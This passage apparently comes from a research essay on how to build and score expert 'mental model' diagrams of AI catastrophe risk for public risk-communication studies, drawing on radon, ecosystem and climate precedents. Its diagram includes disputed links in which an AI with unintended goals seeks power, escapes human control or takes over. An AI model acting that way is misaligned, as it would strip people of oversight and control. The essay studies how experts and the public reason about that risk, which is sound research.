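| Background | General knowledge about the subject | "Companies train AI on lots of text" |
| Valuation | A judgment of good or bad | "A machine shouldn't decide who gets a loan" |

Researchers with larger samples usually ask people whether particular statements are true. The review *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication* describes a radon study that offered five answers: true, maybe true, don't know, maybe false and false. Another study removed the neutral option, which forced people to lean one way. Removing it would be a mistake for a disputed link, where "don't know" may be the most reasonable answer. The review also warns of a bias when the same researchers write both the message and the test, since people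 who read the message have seen the answers. On a contested subject, the researchers' choice of expert could also bias the test.

### One statement, coded twice

Suppose an interviewee called Maria says, "The companies are all racing each other, so they'll build it whether it's safe or not. Then we'll let it run everything because it's cheaper, and one day we won't be able to take it back."

Her first sentence matches the accepted link from competition to capable AI, so the coder can record a correct belief. If she had said that companies would soon give up because AI makes no money, the coder could have recorded a misconception, since no group in the cases holds that view. If she had not mentioned why companies build AI, the coder could have recorded a gap, which a brochure might usefully fill.

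Maria says nothing about AI systems seeking power, so she would score lower if the reference model came from Soares than if it came from Narayanan. Under Soares's model, the coder would record that she had missed one of the main causes of catastrophe, and the brochure would then explain why an AI might try to escape human control. Under Narayanan's, she would have missed nothing, because he worries about people handing power to AI and doesn't think the danger depends on AI seeking it.

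The score would therefore reflect the researcher's choice of expert, not whether Maria was mistaken. Using the marked diagram, the coder would write "not mentioned, existence disputed". If Maria had explicitly denied that AI would ever seek power, the coder would record that she agreed with some experts and disagreed with others.

Maria's silence may not even mean that she doubts the link, because people leave out much of their reasoning when they talk. Using language models, Truong and colleagues classified 32.3% of the causal premises in podcast guests' arguments as unstated, and many of those guests argue about AI for a living. After Maria has finished describing her own view, the interviewer could ask whether an AI might try to gain power for itself. The coder could then record whether she accepts the link, rejects it or hasn't thought about it.

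A survey can still test knowledge of a disputed link by asking whether experts disagree about it. A researcher can't fairly mark either "true" or "false" as the correct answer to "An AI with the wrong goals would try to gain power over people." But "Experts disagree about whether an AI with the wrong goals would try to gain power over people" is true, and someone who answers "false" has misunderstood the debate, whichever side they favor.

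### How earlier studies handled experts who disagreed

Researchers had little trouble building an expert model of radon risk. One physicist drew a diagram of the risk in a house with a crawlspace, and several other experts agreed with it. Some later studies began with official documents. The COVID-19 study used a public health institute's web pages as its expert model. *How Dutch orthopedic healthcare professionals perceive antibiotic resistance* drafted a diagram from official web pages and improved it in discussions with experts. Starting from official documents works when an institution can speak for most of its field, but no institution can yet do that for AI catastrophe.

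Lazo and colleagues asked five professors what "ecosystem" means and found that experts disagreed and the term was very flexible. A worm's ecosystem might be tiny, while a migratory duck's might stretch from North to South America. The researchers wrote the group's terms on cards and gave them to six ecologists, one at a time. Each ecologist arranged the cards, added or removed some, and drew and described the connections. As a check, the researchers gave the last ecologist blank cards and got a similar result.

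The researchers then merged the six diagrams by keeping every concept that appeared in at least half of them. They left out the diagram from the group discussion because the professors might have influenced one another. They knew of no standard cutoff, but most concepts appeared in well over or well under half of the diagrams, so a slightly different cutoff would have changed little.

Merging the diagrams played down processes such as evolution and nutrient cycling, which the ecologists had stressed. Their descriptions of an ecosystem changed with the process they had in mind, but the merged diagram mainly shows a hierarchy of parts, such as soil, water and species. Lazo and colleagues acknowledge that it may be crucial to show the processes more explicitly.

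For a study of how climate change affects ecosystems, Granger Morgan planned instead to question a small number of leading ecologists intensively, because the subject was complex and the experts did not agree. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin go further for contested subjects that involve values. They consider it an ethical requirement to include experts with opposing views, and recommend confidentiality so that experts can depart from the norms of their field. Their advice covers who should be on the panel, but not how to draw the experts' disagreements.

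The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarizes climate research for governments, marks uncertainty with phrases such as "very likely" and "virtually certain". Readers often take "very likely" to mean something weaker than the panel intended. A table that translates the phrases into numbers helps little unless the numbers also appear beside the phrases. On a diagram of AI risk, a label such as "disputed" could similarly suggest anything from one dissenting expert to an even split, so the diagram should state what each side believes.

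However, the panel's uncertainty is mostly about the parameters of a causal model that scientists largely share. They are confident that human activity is changing the climate, but less certain when and where the worst floods and heat waves will occur.

Engineers who study polluted land offer a closer precedent for AI. They start with a conceptual model of how a contaminant might move through the ground, and mistakes in that model are often a major source of error in the final result. *A Bayesian belief network approach for assessing uncertainty in conceptual site models* therefore uses a Bayesian network to assess uncertainty in the conceptual model itself.

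### One diagram, several diagrams or marks

A single merged diagram is easiest to use because a coder can compare every interview with the same list of links. *Heterogeneity in mental models* (van den Broek, 2018) describes combining everyone's answers as a popular way to analyze mental models, even when participants come from different groups. For AI catastrophe, the merged diagram would depend heavily on who was on the panel. If three of six experts drew the link from unintended goals to power-seeking, the rule used for ecosystems would keep it, because half of the panel included it. If Thorstad replaced one of those three, only a third would include it and the link would be dropped. A coder would then treat Maria's not mentioning the link as correct rather than as a gap.

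A merged diagram may also describe a view that nobody holds. In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor similarly warn against mixing their forecast with *AI 2027*, because each is a set of beliefs that support one another.

Separate diagrams would preserve these sets of beliefs. An interviewer could use one diagram based on Carlsmith, one based on Narayanan and Kapoor, and one for people who think misuse is the main danger. But it is unclear how many diagrams would be enough. Ten of Carlsmith's twelve reviewers wanted to change something in his structure, and 29 of the 70 mechanisms in the podcast study appear in only one argument. A coder would also have to go through each transcript several times, and a lay person's beliefs might match part of every diagram.

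A single diagram with the disputed parts marked is the best choice for this subject. It gives every coder the same list of links without presenting disputed beliefs as facts. It also separates questions that a communicator can answer, such as why companies build AI, from those on which the public should hear more than one view.

The reference model's main weakness is that, unlike separate diagrams, it doesn't show which beliefs experts hold together. Experts dispute the sign or existence of four of its links. If each link had only two possible answers, there would be 2⁴ = 16 combinations, most of which probably have no defenders. Researchers could reduce this problem by recording which combination each expert on their panel accepts. They could then tell whether a lay person's answers resemble those of an actual expert or mix positions that experts rarely hold together.

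The marks could also include the range of estimates instead of an average. For the link from power-seeking to loss of control, a range from the superforecasters' 5% to Carlsmith's 40% would show the disagreement, whereas the average would be 22.5%, which neither side proposed.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, offers a formal way to do this. Its example is a die that certainly has a star on one side and might have one on three others. The "belief" in rolling a star is 1/6, and its "plausibility" is 4/6. The gap between the two shows how much is unknown.

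The same idea could summarize experts' views of a link. Suppose four out of ten experts draw the link, three reject it and three have never considered it. Those last three might accept it after some thought, so the diagram could show a range from 4/10 to 7/10. This range is a share of experts, not the probability that the link exists, but it would keep readers from mistaking the three who had never considered the link for skeptics.

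### Objections to the marked diagram

Some of the agreement may come from the forms people filled in. The superforecasters used Carlsmith's six steps because he supplied them, and the forecasters' reactions all concerned questions the organizers had chosen. An accepted link therefore needs support from people who used their own words. The four accepted links pass this test, but it is a weak test. A better test would be to give experts a blank page, as Lazo and colleagues gave their last ecologist blank cards, and check whether they drew these links without help.

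The participants are also a narrow selection of experts, and the cases overlap. Kokotajlo and Lifland both reviewed Carlsmith's report and helped write *AI 2027*, and Open Philanthropy was involved in both Carlsmith's report and the forecasters' debate. Field's survey reached a wider group, but only about 10% of those invited responded. These cases show what some strongly opposed people have in common, but not how many experts would accept a given link, and they may have missed views that neither side of this debate represents.

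The diagram is specific enough to be wrong, largely because it leaves out most of the possible links. Eleven nodes allow 11 × 10 = 110 arrows from one node to another, and the diagram has 16 of these, plus the self-improvement loop. For example, it has no arrow directly from competition to mass death. Someone who expects the race for AI to start a nuclear war before anyone builds very capable AI could reject the diagram for lacking that arrow. The marks could be wrong too. If several members of a new panel crossed out an accepted link and gave good reasons, its mark would have to change.

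Its node names are more open to this criticism. The superforecasters gave very different probabilities for Carlsmith's APS systems and for artificial general intelligence, yet people could call both "capable AI" in conversation. Interviewers and experts therefore need the full definitions, and coders should record what a layperson means by a word such as "takeover" before they assign it to a node.

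Many earlier diagrams assume a sudden takeover by an AI with its own goals, which would make them a poor guide to other fears. Deleting the power-seeking node tests whether this diagram has the same fault. The deletion removes three links and leaves fourteen. Competition can still lead to loss of control through handover, and misuse can still lead to mass death, so someone who thinks AI will always be a tool could use the remaining diagram.

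However, the arrows don't show how long anything takes. The two groups of forecasters gave median dates four centuries apart for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future, yet both groups could have the same path through the diagram in mind. Interviewers should ask laypeople how quickly they expect events to happen, because someone who imagines four centuries of gradual change may want different policies from someone who imagines twenty years.

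The diagram also has no outcome for a future in which people survive and stay in charge but live badly. The skeptical forecasters thought such a future much more likely than extinction by 2100. A lay person who fears permanent surveillance by a human government would find misuse and serious harm in the diagram, but not the future they fear. The coder would need a new code for that future. If many interviewees described it, the researcher should add it as a twelfth node and ask the experts which links lead to it.
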